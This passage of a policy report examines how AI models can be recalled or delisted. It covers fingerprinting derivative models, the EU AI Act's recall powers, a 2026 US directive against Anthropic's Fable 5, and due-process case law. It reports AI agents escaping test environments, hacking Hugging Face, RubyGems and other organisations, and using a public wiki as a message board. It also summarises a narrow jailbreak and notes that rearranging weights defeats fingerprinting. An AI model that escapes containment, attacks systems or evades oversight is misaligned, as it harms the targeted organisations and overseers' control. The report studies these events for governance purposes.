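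Shutdowns also become harder as a product ages and more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anyone depended on either by then.

Companies have since used several of these measures. Anthropic left the core of Fable 5 unchanged and added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. When it detects the technique that had alarmed the government, it blocks the request from Fable 5 and passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic claims a success rate above 99% in tests. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the stricter screening also blocks more legitimate programming work.

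Formal standards have changed less. In 2023, NIST's risk framework already called for organisations to have ways of deactivating AI systems and to assign responsibility for doing so. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes this among its minimum steps for developers of the largest models. Both documents are voluntary, so a developer can still release a model without a tested shutdown plan unless another rule requires one.

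### Finding derivative models

A recall that names only the original model will miss many of the models people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of the Hugging Face downloads it examined went to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with further general training, and 4% to compressed versions. Compression usually means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. People also merge several models by combining their weights, or train a new model on an old one's outputs.

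A derivative does not always inherit the defect, since further training on clean data can weaken a planted behaviour. Regulators therefore have reason to test derivatives, though they have to find them first. Recalling every derivative without testing would penalise people whose models are harmless.

| Version | Does a file hash match? | Does a weight fingerprint match? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes |
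| Fine-tuned | No | Usually |
| Compressed | No | Usually, though some formats are unreadable |
| Merged | No | Often, and it may show the proportions |
| Trained on outputs | No | No |

A weight fingerprint is a sample of the model's numbers, which ordinary fine-tuning changes very little. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads weights at the same positions in every model and compares them. It needs 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. In a test on public models, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases and made no false match in 107 comparisons. One compressed model had a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that the test was small.

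Merged models are harder to trace, but the arithmetic is fairly simple. If a merged model takes a share α of its weights from parent A and the rest from parent B, then at each position

merged weight ≈ α × A's weight + (1 − α) × B's weight

Suppose that at one position A has the value 0.5, B has 1.0 and the merged model has 0.7. Then 0.7 = 0.5α + 1.0(1 − α), so α = 0.6, and the mixture is 60% A. A single position proves nothing, so the tool uses about half a million. For a merge of three models in published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, but it labelled the result ambiguous because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The tool also needs a list of possible parents.

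Similarity alone does not show which of two models came first. This matters because recalling the child would leave the parent in circulation. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a method that infers which came first by comparing both with other models. It got all 37 parent-child links right in three families of models, even after the researchers had compressed every model. When models had been merged, it could usually tell that the result was the descendant, but not which models had gone into it.

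None of these methods can detect distillation. A student model trained on a teacher's outputs has its own weights, so its fingerprint does not match the teacher's, even though it can pick up the teacher's traits, as the previous section described. Someone can also defeat the comparison by rearranging a model's weights. And a regulator needs the weights to take a fingerprint, so a company can hide a derivative by running it privately on its own servers. Casper and colleagues discuss watermarks, recognisable patterns that a developer puts in the weights before release, but these too can be hard to make durable.

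Bin Adil and Aamir set their thresholds to avoid false accusations, and their tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with a particular parent model. That is enough to open an investigation but would be weak evidence for putting a company on a denylist.

### Why licence records lose the trail

Records could cover some cases that fingerprints miss, because a developer can document that it trained a model on another model's outputs. But more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models there, found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to child. The original conditions, which might include a duty to respond to recalls, can therefore be lost.

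Licence terms can also disappear at the last step, when somebody builds a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of such steps replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. A later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence. Licences written for AI models, which often prohibit certain uses, survived the step from model to application only 4.2% of the time. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a model for writing code, and had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's terms.

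The researchers nevertheless found those applications by searching public code for calls to the model. This may be a better way to deliver a recall notice than following the licences, but it does not work for private code, which probably includes most hospital software.

### What happened to withdrawn files

One useful example is the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator, which began with a dataset. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other products, contained 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them, according to the technology news site 404 Media. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, removed it from its own site and Hugging Face and later published a cleaned version, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back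 Online After Being Cleaned*.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still easy to download about eight months after the report. Runway, which had published the model, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of old research models rather than a recall.

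Copies of Runway's withdrawn model are still on Hugging Face. Comfy-Org's archive page there, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, offers a file with exactly the same hash as Runway's original and a version converted to a more compact number format. A hosting site that checked new files against a list of hashes would have caught the exact copy but missed the converted one, although both contain essentially the same model. Comfy-Org says it keeps the archive for testing and compatibility, so people who keep a withdrawn model online do not necessarily intend to misuse it.

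In a second case, advance notice undermined the removal. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced that it would ban models designed to imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short time before removing them. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

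Neither case was a full recall, because nobody ordered holders to delete their copies and the hosting sites did not act together. Still, the two cases suggest that a regulator should contact all the major hosting sites before it announces anything, and that the sites should compare fingerprints as well as hashes.

### Users who lose a model

Advance notice is dangerous when people can copy a model's files, but people who depend on a hosted model need it. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI gives about six months' notice before ordinary retirements of its generally available models and Anthropic gives 60 days, while preview models may get only two weeks. A safety recall may come with no notice. When Fable 5 went offline, new sessions moved to another model, but running sessions ended in errors and software that requested Fable 5 by name stopped working, according to am.ee's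 *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

Businesses sometimes use several cloud providers so that a failure at one does not stop their work. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted by InfoCom, points out that this does not help if a government acts against the model's developer, because every provider then loses the same model. A hospital would need a backup model from a different developer and would have to test it in advance.

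Falling back to an older model from the same developer is quicker, but the older model may have the same defect, particularly if one model was made from the other. It may also be unable to do the job. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model that can consider less text at once will reject requests that are too long for it. If Larkfield's old model cannot read a 20-page referral, the hospital has a fallback only for its shorter letters.

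Shutting down a companion app can distress its users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites research on the closure of one such app, Soulmate AI. Some users regarded the loss as a technical matter, while others experienced it as something like a death. Such distress doesn't justify keeping a dangerous companion bot running, but its provider should explain the closure and direct distressed users to human help.

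### What remains after shutdown

Even a recall that stops every copy does not undo the model's past decisions. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) lists six things that can outlast an AI system: public distrust, responsibility that nobody accepts, lost human skills, contaminated records, working procedures built around the system, and unrepaired harm to people.

If Larkfield's model had wrongly labelled letters as routine, those labels would still be in patients' files. The hospital's staff might keep sorting by them, or another developer might train a model on them. If the nurses who used to sort letters had left or were out of practice, the plan to fall back on human sorting might not work.

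Frimpong's best-documented case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Authorities took more than 1,600 children from their homes. In 2021, well after the tax authority had stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Most of this harm came from using the system, not from withdrawing it, so the case mainly shows that shutting down a system does not correct its earlier decisions.

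Frimpong's other case is much weaker. Amazon developed a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and dropped the project when it could not reliably correct the bias. He admits that nobody has published evidence of how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring, so any claim of lasting influence is an inference.

He proposes a checklist for shutting down an AI system. The organisation would preserve its decision records, look for contaminated data, check whether staff can do the work without the system, keep appeals open and name a person responsible for repairs. Preserving the records could conflict with a recall order that requires a company to destroy the model and everything connected with it. If Larkfield deleted its logs, patients could no longer find out whether the model had delayed their treatment. A deletion order should therefore cover the weights but require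 the company to keep a secure record of the model's decisions.

Frimpong doubts that many organisations would follow the checklist voluntarily, since they would be collecting evidence against themselves. He suggests making it a condition of public contracts or licences, with some legal protection for those who report honestly, as in aviation. That protection should cover the act of reporting but not the underlying harm, or a company could avoid compensating its victims by reporting their injuries promptly.

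## Which authorities can order a model off the market, and what happened when one did?

Several authorities can order a model off the market in their own territory, but none can do so worldwide. The EU has the most detailed powers and has not yet used them to remove a model. The United States has no law designed for removing models, but in June 2026 a letter from its Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users worldwide.

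### Recalling an AI system in the EU

The AI Act separates AI systems, the products people use, from the general-purpose models inside them. National market surveillance authorities, the officials who also take unsafe toys off the shelves, handle most systems. The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79* runs as follows:

1. An authority has good reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and checks whether the system complies with the Act.
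2. If it does not, the authority tells the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company gets at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law sets a shorter limit.
3. The company has to deal with every copy it has supplied in the EU, not just those in the authority's own country.
4. If the company fails to act in time, the authority bans, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member countries.
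5. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take suitable action in their own markets. The period is 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans.

One country's decision can therefore take effect across the EU without a vote. The 15 days are a maximum, so an authority that thought Larkfield's referral sorter was endangering patients could give the company just one day.

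Article 79 requires a breach of the Act as well as a danger. (Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.) Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*, but this summer's amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Until those duties take effect, a recall would have to be based mainly on the Act's bans, such as the one on harmfully manipulative systems, or on its transparency rules, which require a chatbot to tell users that it is an AI.

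The amendments also moved supervision of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises a chatbot that a small company builds on OpenAI's model. There are exceptions for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and for some uses by police, courts and banks.

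The Office has all the powers of a national authority over the systems it supervises, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, seal its records and recall the product. It only has to notify the national authority first.

### From an evaluation to a recall request

General-purpose models have separate rules, which the AI Office also enforces. Providers have had to follow these rules since August 2025. The Office's powers to enforce them took effect a year later, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. The Office can proceed in four steps:

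1. **Information.** It asks the provider for documents, such as safety tests and summaries of training data.
2. **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a large-scale risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. **Structured dialogue.** It can discuss the problem with the provider, which may offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.
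4. **Request for measures.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the access to include the model's weights, the servers that run it, and everything the provider's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logs of what the testers do.

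*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the binding offers to those in EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour. A binding offer seems the most likely way for a serious case to end. The provider avoids a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission gets a promise it can enforce without proving in court that a recall was necessary. The Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks the promise.

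The Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions, which it calls its "first tool of choice" in a notice on the European Commission's website, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat this condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it requires less evidence for the harshest measure than for a milder one, though a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall.

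### What a "request" compels

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He puts the maximum for withholding information or access at 1%, but Article 101 sets the same 3% limit for those offences.

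Even a fine of this size may not make a provider withdraw a profitable model. Suppose a provider has worldwide sales of €20 billion a year, including €3 billion in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide sales, or €600 million, which equals 2.4 months of its EU sales. If the provider expected only one fine, it might pay and keep the model running.

A penalty that grew for as long as the provider refused would solve this. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set the amount, but the sentence that grants the power mentions only fines, so it is unclear whether the Commission could impose a daily penalty.

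In an emergency, the Commission can issue orders as well as requests. The July regulation lets it order interim measures, including preventing a model from being made available on the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

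Providers may be able to challenge this power in court. The AI Act asked the Commission to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that a power to take models off the market overnight goes beyond this, and that only the EU's legislators could create it. The Commission has not used the power yet, so no court has had to decide.

Being based in the US does not put a developer beyond the regulator's reach, according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted by The Next Web. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

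### Recalling a model without a definition

The EU AI Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" only for AI systems, but Article 93 lets the Commission request the recall of a model. The Act's definition of "making available on the market" covers both systems and models. The Commission's power to ask a provider to stop supplying a model is therefore clear, while its power to ask for a recall is less certain.

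Applying the definition for systems to a hosted model works well enough, because the provider can stop answering requests from the EU.

A recall under Article 93 works badly for an open-weight model. Suppose another company published the weights on which Larkfield built its referral sorter, and the Commission asks that company to recall them. The company deletes the files from its website and publishes a warning, and could then reasonably say that it had done all it could. Article 93 applies only to the model's provider, so Larkfield and its 400 hospitals don't have to do anything. To stop the referral sorter, a national authority would have to start a separate case under Article 79 and show that Larkfield's system broke the Act.

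The most useful recall power over a product like ChatGPT may be the ordinary power to recall AI systems. The AI Office can use it because OpenAI makes both the product and the model, and the definition fits. But it does not cover the many products other companies have built on the same model.

### The EU's inquiries into escaped agents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations over the internet during testing. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* describes how they did it. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the company's internal software. Claude already had real internet access because a testing partner had misconfigured the exercise. It got into the organisations' systems with fairly simple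 techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's formal powers took effect within days, and it first used the mildest, which is requesting information. In late August it sent requests to more than 30 providers, mainly those not already talking to the AI Office, according to Cornelißen. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

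More reports of misbehaving agents followed. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On 11 September, researchers described an attack by OpenAI's agents in May on RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The same day, a journalist asked the Commission whether it could do anything about such incidents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely, but points out that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned one in connection with specific incidents.

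The Commission also wants to rely less on what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The Office asked, for example, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

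The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

Formal proceedings can lead to a fine, but they still fall far short of a recall. Christoph uses the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining its powers under that law, and others against TikTok and Meta, but none led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office is also small for its task. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

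Relations with the United States are another reason for caution. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July, according to The Next Web. A recall of an American company's main product would cost that company far more than the fine cost Google.

### Does the Act apply to a model under test?

Both sets of hacks happened during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover models still being tested. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

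Whether the exclusion applies depends largely on which models were involved. If a company was testing a model it already sold in the EU, the exclusion should not apply, because it ends when a model goes on the market.

The official's argument is harder to reconcile with the Act's text if the model was unreleased. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Nobody has supplied an unreleased agent to anyone, even when it affects the market by breaking into somebody's servers.

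Bloomberg's sources describe another route: treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them. This route is a better fit because the problem was how the companies ran their tests. But the duty applies to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and a company could object that an unreleased model does not meet that definition.

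A recall would be ill-suited to either case. A company cannot recall a model it has not released, and withdrawing a released model would not make the company's test environments more secure. A binding promise to isolate tests properly would address the fault.

### Suspension in China

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI let regulators warn a provider or order it to correct a breach. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The internet regulator can arrange technical measures against services from abroad, which would normally mean blocking access. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China but exclude a company's internal research, so an agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory might raise the same question as in the EU.

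These powers, and the export controls that the United States used in June, compare as follows.

| Authority | What it can remove | Main grounds | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities in the EU | AI systems | A danger and a breach of the Act | The authority can recall the system itself |
| AI Office, for systems | Most systems whose provider made the model | The same | The same |
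| Commission, by request | General-purpose models | "Necessary and appropriate" | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| Commission, in an emergency | General-purpose models | Apparent breach and a risk of serious damage | Untested |
| Chinese regulators | Public generative AI services | Refusal to correct a breach, or a serious case | Suspension, or blocking if the service is foreign |
| US Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to controlled technology | National security | Penalties under export law |

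### The US directive of June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group without some of those safeguards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The safeguards were partly meant to stop people from using the model to find weaknesses in other people's software.

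At the time, the US government had no established procedure for blocking a model. Just Security reports that the Trump administration had scrapped the previous administration's plan to collect developers' safety test results, and that on 2 June 2026 it ordered only a voluntary framework for federal oversight.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening, and its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

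The government eased the restriction on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July, with its new classifier screening requests.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

The government said little about its reasons. The directive cited national security, and an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued it. Just Security cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House and that these led to the letter.

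The rest of this account comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in which the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Programmers make this kind of request every day, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker.

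Anthropic made three main arguments against the directive:

- The technique was narrow. The company distinguishes it from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the launch without finding one.
- It gave attackers nothing new. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that people already knew about, and other public models could find them without any jailbreak.
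- No developer could meet the standard. Every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps, so removing a model for having one would stop almost all new releases.

The third argument is weaker than it looks because the same gap matters more in a stronger model. A government could therefore treat a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 as an emergency and ignore one in a less capable model. Two days before the directive arrived, Anthropic's chief executive had called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat such models pose to national security.

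The disagreement is therefore about the second argument, whether the jailbreak let people do anything dangerous that they could not already do with other models. Anthropic says it did not, but had a great deal of money at stake. The government may have known of something worse, but it gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A product recall needs a more precise description of the defect than that.

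The outcome somewhat favours Anthropic. Fable 5 was allowed to return with a new filter, a much milder measure than a shutdown. The government could have asked for the filter first, perhaps with a deadline of a few days. But the shutdown gave the company a strong reason to build the filter quickly, and nobody could use the technique on Fable 5 in the meantime.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, said that Anthropic had brought the directive on itself with its warnings about AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, agreed that the company had invited strict controls, but called the directive "a significant escalation" in the politicisation of AI. Anthropic, which had just proposed that governments be able to block dangerous models, objected that the directive lacked a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

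### Why a limit on some users stopped everyone

Anthropic shut the models down because it had no quick way to exclude only the people the directive named. The directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*.

A provider can usually estimate where a request comes from, so it can block a country, but it can't tell a French engineer in California from an American one at the next desk. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export (a "deemed export"), so blocking every address outside the country would not have been enough.

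Business customers made this even harder. Greenberg Traurig explains that companies reach a model through their own software, including internal tools and autonomous agents, as well as through the provider's website. Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses Fable 5 to summarise referral letters, and all its staff share one connection. If one nurse is Canadian, Anthropic would have to cut off that nurse but could see only that the requests came from the hospital. The hospital would have to work out which staff to block, and it would have had no notice that it needed to.

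The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company could not let them use the models while they worked on the problem.

An EU recall would probably not spread like this. The AI Act concerns supply on the EU market, which depends mostly on where the customer is. A provider could comply by blocking users in the EU while still serving everyone else.

Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which of their staff and systems can access advanced models, and which of those staff are foreign nationals. If enough customers did this, a provider might be able to obey a similar directive without cutting off Americans. Many employers would also have to check people's nationality before letting them use ordinary office software.

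The directive would count as a recall for foreign users under the AI Act's definition, because it aimed to cut off their access to the models. Americans also lost access as a side effect, but the government had not asked for this, and no official had decided that the models were too dangerous for them.

### How allies reacted

The directive made no exception for friendly governments, many of which were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the directive "baffling", since the administration had been willing to loosen its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

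On 14 June the European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

A week before the directive, a presidential memorandum told US agencies that no company should be able to disable an AI system the US military depends on. Just Security notes that the government then made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum forbids any supplier to do to the United States.

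The allies still use American models. The EU had asked for access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June, and by September its cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. But a government that relies on a hosted American model now knows that it can lose the model in an evening, through a decision it has no say in. A backup from a second American developer would not fully protect it, because the same department could send that developer a letter too.

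## What due process would listings and recalls need?

Due process is the notice, reasons, hearing and independent review that an authority owes someone before a penalty or soon after it. The US government gave Anthropic little of this in June 2026, when its letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left out the details of the security concern. No court seems to have decided what process an authority owes a developer it punishes for breaking an AI safety rule. But judges have reviewed lists of suspected terrorists and military suppliers, and much of their reasoning would apply to an AI denylist.

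### Weighing a hearing against a delay

US courts decide how much procedure is enough by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976. They weigh three things:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the current procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

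George Eldridge wanted a hearing before the government stopped his disability benefits. He lost his case, partly because he could have a full hearing later and would get the missed payments if he won at that hearing.

Judges don't quantify these factors, but a rough calculation shows why the test gives different results for a listing and a recall. Suppose a hearing takes three weeks and reduces the chance of a mistaken decision from 20% to 5%. If a wrongful listing would cost Larkfield £40 million, a prior hearing saves it (0.20 − 0.05) × £40 million = £6 million on average. The delay does the public little harm, because a listing mainly affects future contracts.

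Wrongly switching off Larkfield's referral-letter model for three weeks might cost the company £1 million. If a hearing before each recall would prevent such a mistake 15% of the time, it would save only £150,000 per recall on average. But in the four cases out of five where the authority is right, waiting for a hearing leaves a dangerous model running in 400 hospitals. An urgent recall can therefore come before the hearing, but a listing should normally come after it.

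In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court ruled that city inspectors could seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten without first hearing the company that stored it, because the company could sue afterwards.

### Kadi and the evidence behind a global list

In October 2001 the UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden, Al-Qaeda or the Taliban. The United States had requested the listing. The EU then froze Kadi's funds without telling him what the evidence was.

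In *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council and Commission* (2008), the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled an EU asset freeze that carried out a UN decision. A lower court had held that EU judges could not normally review such a measure. The higher court held that it was reviewing the EU's own regulation, which had to respect fundamental rights whatever its origin.

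The court did not require a warning or hearing before the freeze, since advance notice could have given Kadi time to move his money. But the EU had to give him its reasons at the time of the freeze or as soon as possible afterwards. The court also let the freeze continue for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. A court could likewise leave the recall of a dangerous AI model in force while the regulator redid a defective hearing.

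The European Commission sent Kadi the UN's summary of reasons, considered his comments and kept him on the list. He sued again. In 2013 the European Court of Justice held that the listed person doesn't have to prove the authority's reasons false, because the authority has to show they are well founded. One good reason can support a listing, but the listing needs "a sufficiently solid factual basis".

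The judges examined each of the UN's reasons and found one too vague, because it accused Kadi of owning Albanian firms that funnelled money to extremists but did not name the firms, the extremists or the dates. The others were specific enough, but European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that none had evidence behind it, because the Commission had only the UN's summary. Kadi won, although the UN had already removed him from its list in 2012.

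A global AI denylist would have the same problem if it sent countries only names and short summaries. A national authority could not defend Larkfield's entry in court, so Larkfield might trade freely in one country while its listing still applied in another. Whoever keeps the list should share the evidence with the authorities that enforce it. "Falsified a safety test" would also be too vague as a reason. The entry should identify the test, the model, the date and the true result.

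### The UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 in response to criticism that its sanctions listings had no independent review. The Ombudsperson reviews requests for removal from the list that now covers Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State group. According to the United Nations, the Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, talks to the person who made the request and reports to the committee that manages the list.

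Since 2011 the Ombudsperson's recommendation to delist has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to reject it or a member has the case referred to the Security Council. This partly reverses the rule for listings, under which a single objection keeps a name off the list. By late 2021, 65 petitions had succeeded, removing 60 people and 28 organisations (United Nations, 2021). By 2024 the Ombudsperson's office had completed 108 cases (United Nations, 2024).

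Even so, the European Court of Justice held in 2013 that the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection. Kadi had pointed out that petitioners do not see the evidence, do not always learn which country proposed listing them and cannot address the committee. The Ombudsperson also depends on governments to share their files. The office's mandate needs periodic renewal and currently runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

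An AI denylist could copy the 60-day rule, which stops a committee from keeping a name on the list by doing nothing. Making the reviewer's decision binding would be better, because otherwise a powerful country could keep a rival country's developer on the list.

### Ralls and the right to answer

In 2012, Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought several wind-farm companies near a US Navy site in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, imposed restrictions. They lasted 57 days, until a presidential order replaced them and made Ralls sell (*Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S*, D.C. Circuit, 2014). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2014) puts the resulting losses at $6 million.

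Ralls had met CFIUS officials and submitted evidence, but nobody had told it what the officials were worried about. The court held that this did not give Ralls a real opportunity to respond. Squire Patton Boggs (2014), another law firm, lists the minimum steps the court required: the government must tell the company what it intends to do, show it the evidence and let it reply.

The right covered only unclassified evidence, and the president did not have to disclose his thinking on sensitive security questions. The D.C. Circuit also said it would not judge whether the wind farms threatened national security. A company that wins a case like this can therefore still lose its business if the government follows a fair procedure the second time.

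The government argued that Ralls had a weak claim because it bought the companies knowing that the president might intervene. The judges answered that Ralls fully owned them, and that the government cannot avoid due process by announcing in advance that it may take property. They contrasted Ralls's ownership with claims on Iranian assets that existed only under licences the government could revoke at any time.

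An AI developer that owns its model has a fairly strong constitutional claim to a hearing before a US authority takes the model away. The claim is probably weaker if the developer holds only a permit that the regulator may revoke at will. A law that creates revocable permits should therefore state what notice and hearing their holders will get.

### Xiaomi and thin reasons

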